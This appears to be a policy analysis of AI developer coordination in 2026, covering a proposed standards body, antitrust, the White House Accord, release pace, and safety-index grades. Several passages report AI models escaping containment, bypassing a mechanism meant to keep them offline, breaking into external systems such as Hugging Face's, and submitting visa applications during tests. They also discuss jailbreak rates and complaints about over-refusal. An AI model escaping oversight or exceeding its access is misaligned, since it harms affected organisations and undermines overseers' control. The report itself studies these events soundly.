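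Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three were working on one and credited Hassabis with the idea.

The companies had wanted federal oversight, but Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that the companies had then decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and considered several well-known people for chief executive.

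| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government role | The SEC oversees it | Federal oversight, with help from national laboratories | None |
| Participation | Compulsory for most brokers that serve the public | Voluntary at first, compulsory later | Voluntary |
| Main work | Writes rules, licenses brokers and investigates them | Tests models before release | Sets standards for testing and incident reports, and certifies outside auditors |
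| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | Eventually, no release in the United States | Not specified as of September |

The body does not appear to have launched by early December 2026, so it looks unlikely to be operating before the end of the year, as Hassabis had hoped. Its most promising task may be certifying auditors. Anthropic's policy on rivals requires it to match careful competitors only if it has strong evidence about all of them, and reports by auditors who follow a common standard would be much better evidence than each company's own system card.

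Even so, the plan leaves out the power to keep a model off the market, which would have made Hassabis's proposal more than another voluntary arrangement. Without that power, the body can't give one developer much assurance that another will wait. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates was among those who argued that self-regulation would not be enough. The companies' leaders may agree, since Amodei has also asked for legal requirements, but they are building what they can without Congress.

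### The charge of a cartel

On September 13, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

Cohere has a stake in the outcome because it competes with all three founders and its own safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed. Hassabis had offered some protection against the danger Gomez described, by exempting weaker models and reserving places on the board for independent experts and open-source developers. But a smaller company would lose the exemption just when it became a serious competitor. Its first frontier model would have to pass tests that the established companies had helped to write, and a month's wait harms a startup with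 one product more than it harms Google.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised a similar worry about Amodei. Karpf agreed that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit on all developers tends to preserve their ranking, so the leader has the least to lose. Amodei might be sincere and still be the wrong person to set the pace. The objection applies more strongly to a private standards body than to the evaluators, who mainly constrain the company that gives them access.

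### Antitrust limits on a joint slowdown

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against its harm to competition. They are much stricter about rivals that agree to limit output, as oil producers do in a cartel. A company that breaks the law can face criminal charges, and its customers can sue for three times their losses.

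Alder can lawfully delay its own model. It can probably also agree with Birch on how to test models for hacking ability, if neither uses the talks to discuss prices or launch dates. But if the two agree not to release a model before March, they have restricted what customers can buy, and a court might treat the delay much like a limit on output.

They couldn't safely rely on the defence that less competition is less dangerous. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and claimed that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the law doesn't allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful. Alder's lawyers could try to distinguish the case by arguing that a short delay for a specific safety test makes the product better, but that argument becomes weaker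 as the slowdown gets longer and more general.

Federal oversight would also have helped protect the companies from antitrust suits. Courts have sometimes blocked such suits over conduct that the SEC actively supervises, because the two sets of rules would conflict. A private body with no regulator above it can't expect the same treatment. When the companies gave up on government oversight, they probably lost some legal protection as well as the power to enforce their rules.

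Commentators disagree about whether developers need a special exemption from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks without it. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion or whether companies need clearer guidance from the agencies. The resident evaluators and common tests in Amodei's plan look fairly safe under current law, but an agreed limit on progress does not. Such a limit is also the kind of cooperation that Olson's theory suggests companies will find hardest.

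### Amodei's proposal for a law

A statute would avoid much of this problem, because companies that slowed down would be obeying the government rather than a private agreement. It would also bind developers that had refused to join. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, resident evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and a wider duty to pace the frontier. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time.

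The essay describes how Anthropic tries to influence its rivals without an agreement. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic. Amodei claims that after a few recruits do this, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way to start a race to the top, since developers compete hard for researchers, but the only evidence that it works is Amodei's own account.

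Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting practice but worries that candidates may praise a policy just to fit in. Mowshowitz also agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further and that companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. The larger objection is to Anthropic staying near the front of the race to set an example. Mowshowitz argues that rivals then copy its speed as well as its safety measures, and considers even the best of those measures badly inadequate.

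### Opponents and developers outside the plan

President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" and said "very negative forces" were exaggerating the concerns. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the predictions "irresponsible" and said the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science".

Huang's criticism has some merit, although he sells the chips that developers would buy more slowly if they slowed down. Nobody can measure the chance of human extinction, and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a personal judgement. But the case for pacing doesn't depend on that figure, because AI agents had already broken into real companies during tests, and Amodei's botnet scenario is a forecast about stronger versions of the same behaviour. Trump's opposition is a more practical obstacle, because Amodei's second step needs government support and the third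 is a job for governments. The White House Accord later in 2026 suggests Trump's position was less fixed than these remarks imply.

Two of the five leading American developers, Meta and xAI, are not among the Standards Authority's founders. The other three, which are, had about three-quarters of the five companies' computing power at the end of 2025. Hoffman (2026) reports in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, does not want to take part in such a group. Meta could spoil a slowdown even without being the best developer, as long as it was close enough that customers would switch to its models while the others waited.

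Chinese developers are also outside the plan, so a long slowdown could erase the American lead. If American developers halved their rate of progress while Chinese developers kept up theirs, the 93-day lead that Raschka measured for open-weight models in December would disappear in about six months. The seven-month average lead that Epoch AI found would last 14 months. But the Americans would have to stay at half speed for two years to gain an extra year.

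This calculation is too pessimistic if Chinese developers depend on American discoveries, since they would slow down too. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its chip export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety, so that the leaders can slow down without giving up their advantage. These aims partly conflict, because China has less reason to help slow a race in which the United States is trying to keep it behind. The governments have made a small start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September and Amodei welcomed.

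## The White House Accord and the conduct that followed, September to December 2026

On September 29, 2026, seventeen days after asking the industry to slow down, Amodei signed an agreement at the White House about how AI companies should check their own models. The leaders of Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The signatories included all five leading American developers and their main chip supplier, but not Microsoft or Amazon. President Trump published the document that day as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using "super intelligence" as his new name for AI in general.

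### The four layers

Under the accord, as Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company that trains frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
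3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls as well;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Banks manage risk in a similar way, so that the people who run a control are never the only ones to judge it. AI developers have mostly set their own thresholds, run their own tests and judged the results themselves, so this would be an improvement. But none of the four layers lets an outsider delay a release.

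The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and good practice. The signatories accepted that laws might eventually follow, but the September text had no deadlines or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

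TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. When an audit stays private, the company's directors may learn something from it, but rivals have no more reason to trust that the company is careful.

### How much of it was new

Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already followed several of these practices. The table compares each term with the companies' existing practices.

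| Term | Already in place by September 2026 | What the accord added |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | All six had published a safety framework, though Nvidia's had no capability thresholds in 2025 | An explicit promise to stop unintended hacking |
| Internal checking team | OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group, but most frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 got zero for internal audits | A separate check on the controls at every company |
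| Outside auditor | Government institutes and private evaluators tested some companies' models | A check on the company's controls as well as on particular models |
| Board committee | OpenAI's board had set up a safety committee in 2024 | The same at all six |
| Regular meetings | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI met through the Frontier Model Forum | xAI and Nvidia at the table |

The promise about hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached external systems during tests. Those companies already had controls at the time. Deutscher points out that the OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face's systems had first bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. A promise to have controls therefore matters less than the second and third layers, which are meant to check whether the controls work.

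Some outsiders had already examined safeguards closely. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute access to unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, to models with the guardrails removed and to its internal monitoring models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the American and British institutes tested several versions of the company's jailbreak filters before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. This work was valuable and probably more searching than many audits will be, but the testers were looking for ways around particular defences. An auditor under the accord would also need to check whether a company ran its controls every day and acted on the alerts.

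Nobody has settled what such an audit should contain. The startup AIUC published a standard for AI safety audits in 2025 with input from several AI companies, according to Deutscher. Certifying auditors is one of the jobs planned for the Standards Authority. Until the signatories adopt a common standard, one company's "external auditor" could be a resident team with access to training runs, while another's could be a consultant who reads documents for a week.

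### From signatures to dates

The administration pressed the companies before it set them any deadlines. In October an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, and the new Super Intelligence Task Force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any such rogue behaviour. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) calls the directive a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over the companies. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

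The task force held its first official meeting on October 15. It commissioned a report on AI risk and set up a working group on the accord, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the national cyber director. Another member would build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches and jailbreaks. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

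On December 3, officials and all six companies met and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
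| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The pledges remain voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting. The pledges also set no date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31, before its auditor had examined any controls.

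By early December the accord had produced few visible results. Anthropic had named its evaluators in October, but its promise to admit them predated the accord. No other signatory appears to have announced an auditor or a new board committee under the accord. The December 3 meeting, the only documented one of all six signatories since the signing, produced a timetable but no safety standards. They may have met privately, and three of them were already working on standards for their own planned body.

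The deadlines will still be a useful test of the accord's effect, more so for some companies than for others. Anthropic hiring an auditor would be almost no evidence that the accord mattered. OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators but had given no date, so the accord at least set one. xAI had made no comparable promise in its first reply to Amodei, and it has published safety reports late and with little detail. If it hires a serious auditor by the end of the year, the accord very probably made a difference. The accord requires companies to hire an auditor but not to name one, so outsiders will find out only if xAI discloses it.

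### The pace of releases

The accord's terms concern how companies check their models, not the slower pace discussed earlier that September. OpenAI showed some signs of restraint around the time of the signing. It pulled the release of GPT-6.1, and TechSpot reported that the company had paused training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed. Altman also delayed OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. On the day of the signing, though, OpenAI unveiled products designed to make AI more persistent and independent.

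New models kept coming. The table covers the three companies that are planning the Standards Authority.

| Developer | Earlier release | Releases from October to early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November; GPT-6.2 Sol Pro, November 17 |
| Anthropic | Updated Fable and Mythos models, early September | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, November |
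| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, by July | Gemini 4 Carbon, October 28, for selected users; Gemini 4 Neon, November 18 |

The date for GPT-6.2 Sol Pro is less certain than the others because it comes from a news aggregator, overfeed.news (*OpenAI and Anthropic issue joint statement on cryptography weaknesses*, 2026). Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ranked it third overall, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

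Google's burst of releases is the hardest to reconcile with support for a slowdown, but it broke no promise. Hassabis had wanted a common body to coordinate any slowdown, and none existed yet. Limiting Carbon to selected users was also a form of caution, though a company may limit a launch because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone.

Progress inside OpenAI also seems to have sped up. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case the company's own code. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

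This is one measure from one company, and it mostly covers the period before September, so it can't show whether OpenAI slowed down in the autumn. But if falling loss is a fair guide to ability, it suggests that a developer that waits a month now gives its rivals a bigger advantage than it would have in 2024.

### Why ten weeks cannot settle it

A release reflects decisions the company made long before. GPT-4 finished training about seven months before OpenAI launched it. Companies may move faster now, but the models they released in November 2026 had very probably begun training before Amodei's essay appeared.

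Suppose Alder decided on September 12 to train its future models at half speed. A model that had already finished training would still come out in October or November. One in the middle of reinforcement learning might be delayed by a few weeks. The first model planned from the start on the slower schedule might not appear until well into 2027, and until then Alder's customers would notice little change.

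The period is also too short to measure Alder's release rate. If it normally released a major model every ten weeks, an observer would expect one between the signing and early December. But if it had slowed to one every twenty weeks, there would still be an even chance of a release in that time. One launch is therefore only weak evidence against even a drastic slowdown.

A decision to test finished models for longer should affect release dates sooner. If a company had added a month of testing in September, a model due in November would have slipped to December. Anthropic's releases show no clear sign of such a delay. It released Fable 5 in June, an update in early September and Fable 5.2 in November. The gap between OpenAI's releases may have grown, since it withdrew GPT-6.1 between its two Astra models, but the withdrawal looks like a response to its own security problems. Release dates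 also don't show how long a company spent on testing.

The releases show that no agreement to hold back finished models had taken visible effect by December, but they don't show that the companies abandoned a slowdown. Better evidence would be the start dates of large training runs and the time between the end of training and release, both of which resident evaluators could check.

### Selling models rated Critical

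OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity before releasing it, so the company relied on trained refusals and restricted access to make the model acceptable. It warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop a customer's task, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

That is a commercial cost, and a rival moved the other way in the same week. Anthropic released updated Fable and Mythos models, partly to answer complaints that the originals refused too many legitimate requests, and promised 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. Fewer interventions need not mean weaker protection, because a better filter makes fewer mistakes. But customers can easily notice when a legitimate request is blocked, while hardly any will notice when a dangerous one gets through. Competition for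 customers therefore gives developers a more reliable incentive to reduce refusals than to make their filters safer.

The UK AI Security Institute later tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its hardest simulated company network. The network was hardened, and its designers had not planted a way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the institute reported that both models compromised it without human help in every completed run, doing original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on this network.

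The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results are therefore evidence of the models' capabilities but not of what a paying customer could get them to do. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

OpenAI deserves some credit for giving its own product an unwelcome rating, which a government body then backed up. But the result also means that public safety depends heavily on the safeguards. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra had failed to refuse about one forbidden request in twelve. That figure is not the chance of a successful attack, because a real intrusion takes many steps and the safeguards can interrupt it partway through. But at $168 a run, cost would do little to stop anyone who got past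 them.

The institute published its report on December 1, almost three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale. It may have shared its findings with OpenAI earlier, but until then customers and rivals had to rely on the company's own judgement.

### The joint statement on cryptography

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI published the same text about mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found the danger separately while testing unreleased models. This cryptography depends on problems that computers are not supposed to be able to solve in a useful amount of time. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and were designed to withstand quantum computers.

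The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years early.

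They announced no pause in research or releases. They defended testing models' cryptographic abilities before release, saying defenders need time to react, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

According to press reports, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, had asked AI companies to pause their research on AI-powered cryptography. Unnamed sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did so. Google's research nearly stopped in November, and Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei (2026) confirms the request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* but writes that it is unclear whether every company complied.

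Both accounts can be true if the companies stopped looking for new attacks but kept checking what each new model could do. Either way, the pause covered one narrow field. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger general models in November, and nobody has reported that the NSA asked them to stop training.

The NSA also shaped what the public learned. VandeHei reports that the companies and the administration had discussed the matter privately since the summer. On December 2 the agency urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, sooner than even the companies expected. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued their own appeal the same day. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials saw no immediate threat.

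This is among the strongest examples since 2023 of rivals jointly withholding a discovery. Either company could have won great prestige by announcing it first, but neither did. Because a single party can end the secrecy by talking, two or three companies can keep such a secret much more easily than fifty, which supports the small-group argument.

The effect of the companies' cooperation is harder to judge. Both had reported their findings to the same government, which advised them on what to disclose and when. Both had also seen in June that officials could take a product off the market, so refusing the NSA would have been risky. Their own systems relied on the cryptography in question, which gave them a selfish reason to keep quiet. Withholding an attack method costs a company little revenue, since it could hardly sell one. The research pause was a bigger sacrifice. It lost Anthropic nearly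 two months of work, according to one of Reuters' sources, and frustrated researchers at the companies.

The NSA may tighten the restrictions. Geo News reports that it is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, a first look at any significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do. It is unclear whether these would be formal requirements. They could shut out the foreign researchers at American developers. Altman has accepted the principle, saying the government is right to decide "who sees what when".

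Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would carry on with the research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The companies' own experience supports this, since two of them found weaknesses separately within months of each other. A third developer with similar models could probably do the same and might not tell anyone.

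## What developers did compared with what race models predict

Most of the race models described earlier imply that developers take less care as their rivals get closer. The leading developers did get closer between 2023 and 2026, and outsiders graded their safety practices for much of that time. The most useful grades come from the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute has assessed leading AI companies four times since December 2024.

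### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

For each edition, the institute collects public evidence and companies' survey answers, and sorts them under 33 to 42 indicators. These cover six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Six to eight outside experts then give letter grades in the areas they know best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator matters. They use a fixed standard, so in principle every company could get an A. A company's overall score is the average across the six areas, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0.

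The table combines the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The bottom row is calculated from the scores.

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
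| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| Average of the five American developers | 1.28 | 1.76 | 1.87 | 1.78 |

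The American average rose by almost half in the first year and then fell slightly. A race to the bottom should have lowered it from the start, because in 2025 DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's best public model and Google arguably overtook it. By 2026 the leading models were close in performance. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives the top American model 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464 on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. A 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the American model only about 56% of the time.

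The grades are a rough measure of conduct, though. The institute relies mostly on what companies publish and can't check it, so a company can raise its score by publishing more. In December 2024 only three of the six companies had published a safety framework. The panel and the indicators have also changed between editions. Survey participation has a small effect on scores. OpenAI declined to take part in 2024, which lowered its grade by one step in one area, or about 0.05 points overall, and its overall score rose by 0.78 points in the next edition.

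Two of the six areas help to separate testing from written policy. The risk-assessment grade covers the tests that companies ran on their flagship models, and the safety-framework grade covers the policies they published.

| Company | Risk assessment: Dec 2024, Dec 2025, July 2026 | Safety frameworks: Dec 2024, Dec 2025, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+, B, C+ | D+, C+, B- |
| OpenAI | C, B, C+ | D-, C+, C+ |
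| Google DeepMind | C, C+, C+ | D-, C+, C |
| Meta | D+, D, D+ | F, D+, C- |
| xAI | F, D, D- | F, D+, D |

Testing grades at Anthropic and OpenAI fell in 2026 after rising in 2025. A change in the use of uplift trials may have contributed. These trials measure how much an AI model helps people with a dangerous task, for example by comparing a group that has the model with one that doesn't. In July 2025 the institute credited Anthropic with the only uplift trials on biological risks. A year later, it found that no company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model the institute assessed. The trials are slow, so they are the sort of test a company in a hurry would drop, although Anthropic's stated complaint was that their results were ambiguous and came too late.

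Anthropic's framework grade rose in the next edition after the company dropped its promise to pause. Reviewers praised the new policy's detail but criticised the company for dropping the promise.

### Closer rivals and less testing

The first prediction was that each developer does less for safety when it has more close rivals. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's testing. The company worked on GPT-4's safety for six months, but some testers had less than a week with o3, and people involved blamed competition. The recent fall in risk-assessment grades also fits the prediction. Developers with a large lead should take more time, which fits OpenAI's decision to hold GPT-4 back when it had little public competition and Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview when it seemed to be ahead in hacking ability.

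Other conduct doesn't fit the predictions of race models. OpenAI delayed Astra for four weeks during a close race. Google published its safety documents more promptly in late 2025 than it had in the spring, when it was just catching up. Overall, the models' predictions match developers' conduct moderately well on testing time and poorly on safety practices as a whole.

The decline is easy to overstate using a second series of measurements, in which Stanford researchers score AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's score from 60 to 31. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators for the first time in 2025 and set a higher standard. They also added four companies,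 including xAI, and those four averaged about 22. The 2025 average was still four points higher than in 2023. The rise of more than 20 points between 2023 and 2024, when the indicators stayed the same, is easier to trust than the fall that followed.

### News of a rival's strength

The second prediction is that a race speeds up when developers learn that a rival is close, and that an agreement is more stable when they can see a rival's models. Altman's promise to "pull up some releases" after DeepSeek R1 is the clearest support for the first part, but it is a single case, and only one product, Deep Research, may have come out much earlier because of it.

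Developers now learn about their rivals almost continuously. Outside testers rank new models within days, and since April 2026 Google has been able to use Anthropic's Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Because this information arrives so steadily, its effect is very hard to separate from the effect of the race itself. No developer appears to have relaxed on learning that it was far ahead, but none has publicly held a wide lead for long.

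The second half of the prediction is almost untested, because the companies never made a general agreement to hold back finished models. The closest they came was their secrecy about cryptographic weaknesses. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each knew that the other had made similar discoveries, and neither had broken that secrecy. The NSA was also watching both companies, and that alone may explain why they kept it.

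### Developers just behind the leaders

Race models predict that companies slightly behind will take more risks than the leader, and the July 2026 grades seem consistent with this. Among the five American developers, the three with the most computing power had the three best grades, Meta was fourth on both measures, and xAI was last on both. xAI also published its Grok 4 model card six weeks late.

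Anthropic is a large exception to the prediction that developers who are behind will cut corners on safety to catch up. It had less computing power than OpenAI or Google at the end of 2025, yet it has come first in every edition of the ranking. Meta, which was also behind, has doubled its score since 2024. The best-documented rushed test was OpenAI's test of GPT-4o, and OpenAI was one of the leaders. The ranking could also reflect resources, since a larger company can afford a larger safety team.

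Race models also predict that developers with no chance of winning will drop out. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have trailed the American developers throughout but are still releasing AI models. Their poor grades are weak evidence of recklessness because the institute scores companies on self-governance and information sharing, which it acknowledges are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China also already regulates advanced AI, so companies there have less to promise voluntarily.

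Differences among the five American developers are harder for any race model to explain. All five face similar competition, but the gap between the best and worst scores grew from 1.48 points in December 2024 to 2.01 in July 2026. Stanford HAI concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, and much less on industry-wide incentives. The same seems true of safety more generally. The third prediction matches the bottom of the American ranking but not the top.

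### Restraint when the danger is shared

The timing of events in 2026 fits the fourth prediction, that developers show restraint only when a shared danger looks large and close. Before that year, they had mostly made promises, run tests and held discussions. After their models began breaking into real organisations' systems, OpenAI paused some training, Amodei asked for a slower pace, and three rivals started planning a standards body.

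Developers' public statements had changed before their conduct did. The institute notes that by early July, before the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option to slow or pause development. It also notes that Hassabis had said he would support a pause. Each call depended on well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to pause first. The proposals also did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

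Players in an assurance game who don't trust each other would make these statements, but so would a company in a prisoner's dilemma that wanted credit for caution and expected never to have to act on it. OpenAI's later pause slightly favours the assurance-game reading, because the company briefly went first. But no rival publicly joined it, and strong new models kept coming out in the autumn. The fourth prediction fits the timing of restraint fairly well. It is less clear that the companies ever considered the danger large enough for their behaviour to test the prediction that they would stop racing.

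### Promises without penalties

The fifth prediction, that companies keep promises without sanctions as long as doing so requires little sacrifice, has been the most accurate. Companies kept their promises to join forums and label AI-generated media, but weakened their promises to pause, which could have required them to give up a lead. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

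The prediction was less accurate about timing. It was that developers would break or rewrite a promise when doing so would win a lead, most likely soon after a rival had done the same. Anthropic widened its exception for careless rivals in October 2024, OpenAI added its own clause six months later, and Anthropic dropped the promise to pause ten months after that. Each time, the company changed its terms before there was any public sign that the old ones were about to stop a release. Lawyers and policy staff can foresee when a promise will become a burden, and rewriting it early is less embarrassing than breaking it.

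Companies also broke some promises that were easy to keep. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories never published the framework they had promised, although writing one takes few resources. Anthropic kept a more demanding promise, to let outside evaluators work inside the company, within about five weeks. The difficulty of keeping a promise therefore explains much of the record, but how much a company cares may also matter. Almost any theory of business implies that companies keep easy promises more reliably than demanding ones, so the success of this prediction is little evidence for race models in particular.

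### The race to the top

An alternative to the first prediction is that competition can also improve safety. Amodei argues that a developer near the front can influence others by setting an example, and Tegmark has promoted a race to the top in videos accompanying the Future of Life Institute's index. Customers might prefer a safer model, and researchers might prefer a more careful employer, as Amodei says Anthropic's recruits do. Companies also dislike looking worse than their competitors, and the institute designed its index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Once one company has shown that a safeguard works, others can copy it easily and find it harder to call it impossible.

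The spread of safety frameworks is the strongest case of developers departing from what race models predict. Anthropic published a framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies now have similar ones. Williams and Freund write that many of these companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's. The framework Anthropic wrote for itself also became the basis for laws in California, New York and the EU.

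Copying explains the content of those frameworks better than their timing. Anthropic supplied a design, and governments got most of the industry to use it. Nine of the eleven frameworks followed only after governments had collected signatures in Seoul and set a deadline.

A smaller example involves whistleblowing policies, which tell staff how to report dangers and protect them when they do. OpenAI published its policy after the press revealed that it had bound staff to restrictive non-disparagement terms. In July 2025 the institute urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish theirs too. By June 2026 Anthropic had done so, and Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some details. One full success in four within a year is respectable for a ranking that cannot punish anyone, though publishing a policy also requires little sacrifice.

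*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests a limit to how far reputation can push developers to be transparent. The five Frontier Model Forum members it scored ranked in the middle, far below IBM's 95 and well above xAI's 14. The researchers' explanation is that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. Such pressure would raise the worst performers towards the average but no further.

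Companies can copy a retreat as easily as an improvement. One reviewer for the 2026 AI Safety Index thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another objected that developers generally excuse themselves from strict rules when competitors don't follow similar ones, and said this encourages a race to the bottom. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard when the cost is similar, which is the clause best suited to a race to the top. Williams and Freund welcomed the clause and encouraged other companies to adopt a similar one, but no other leading developer is known to have done so.

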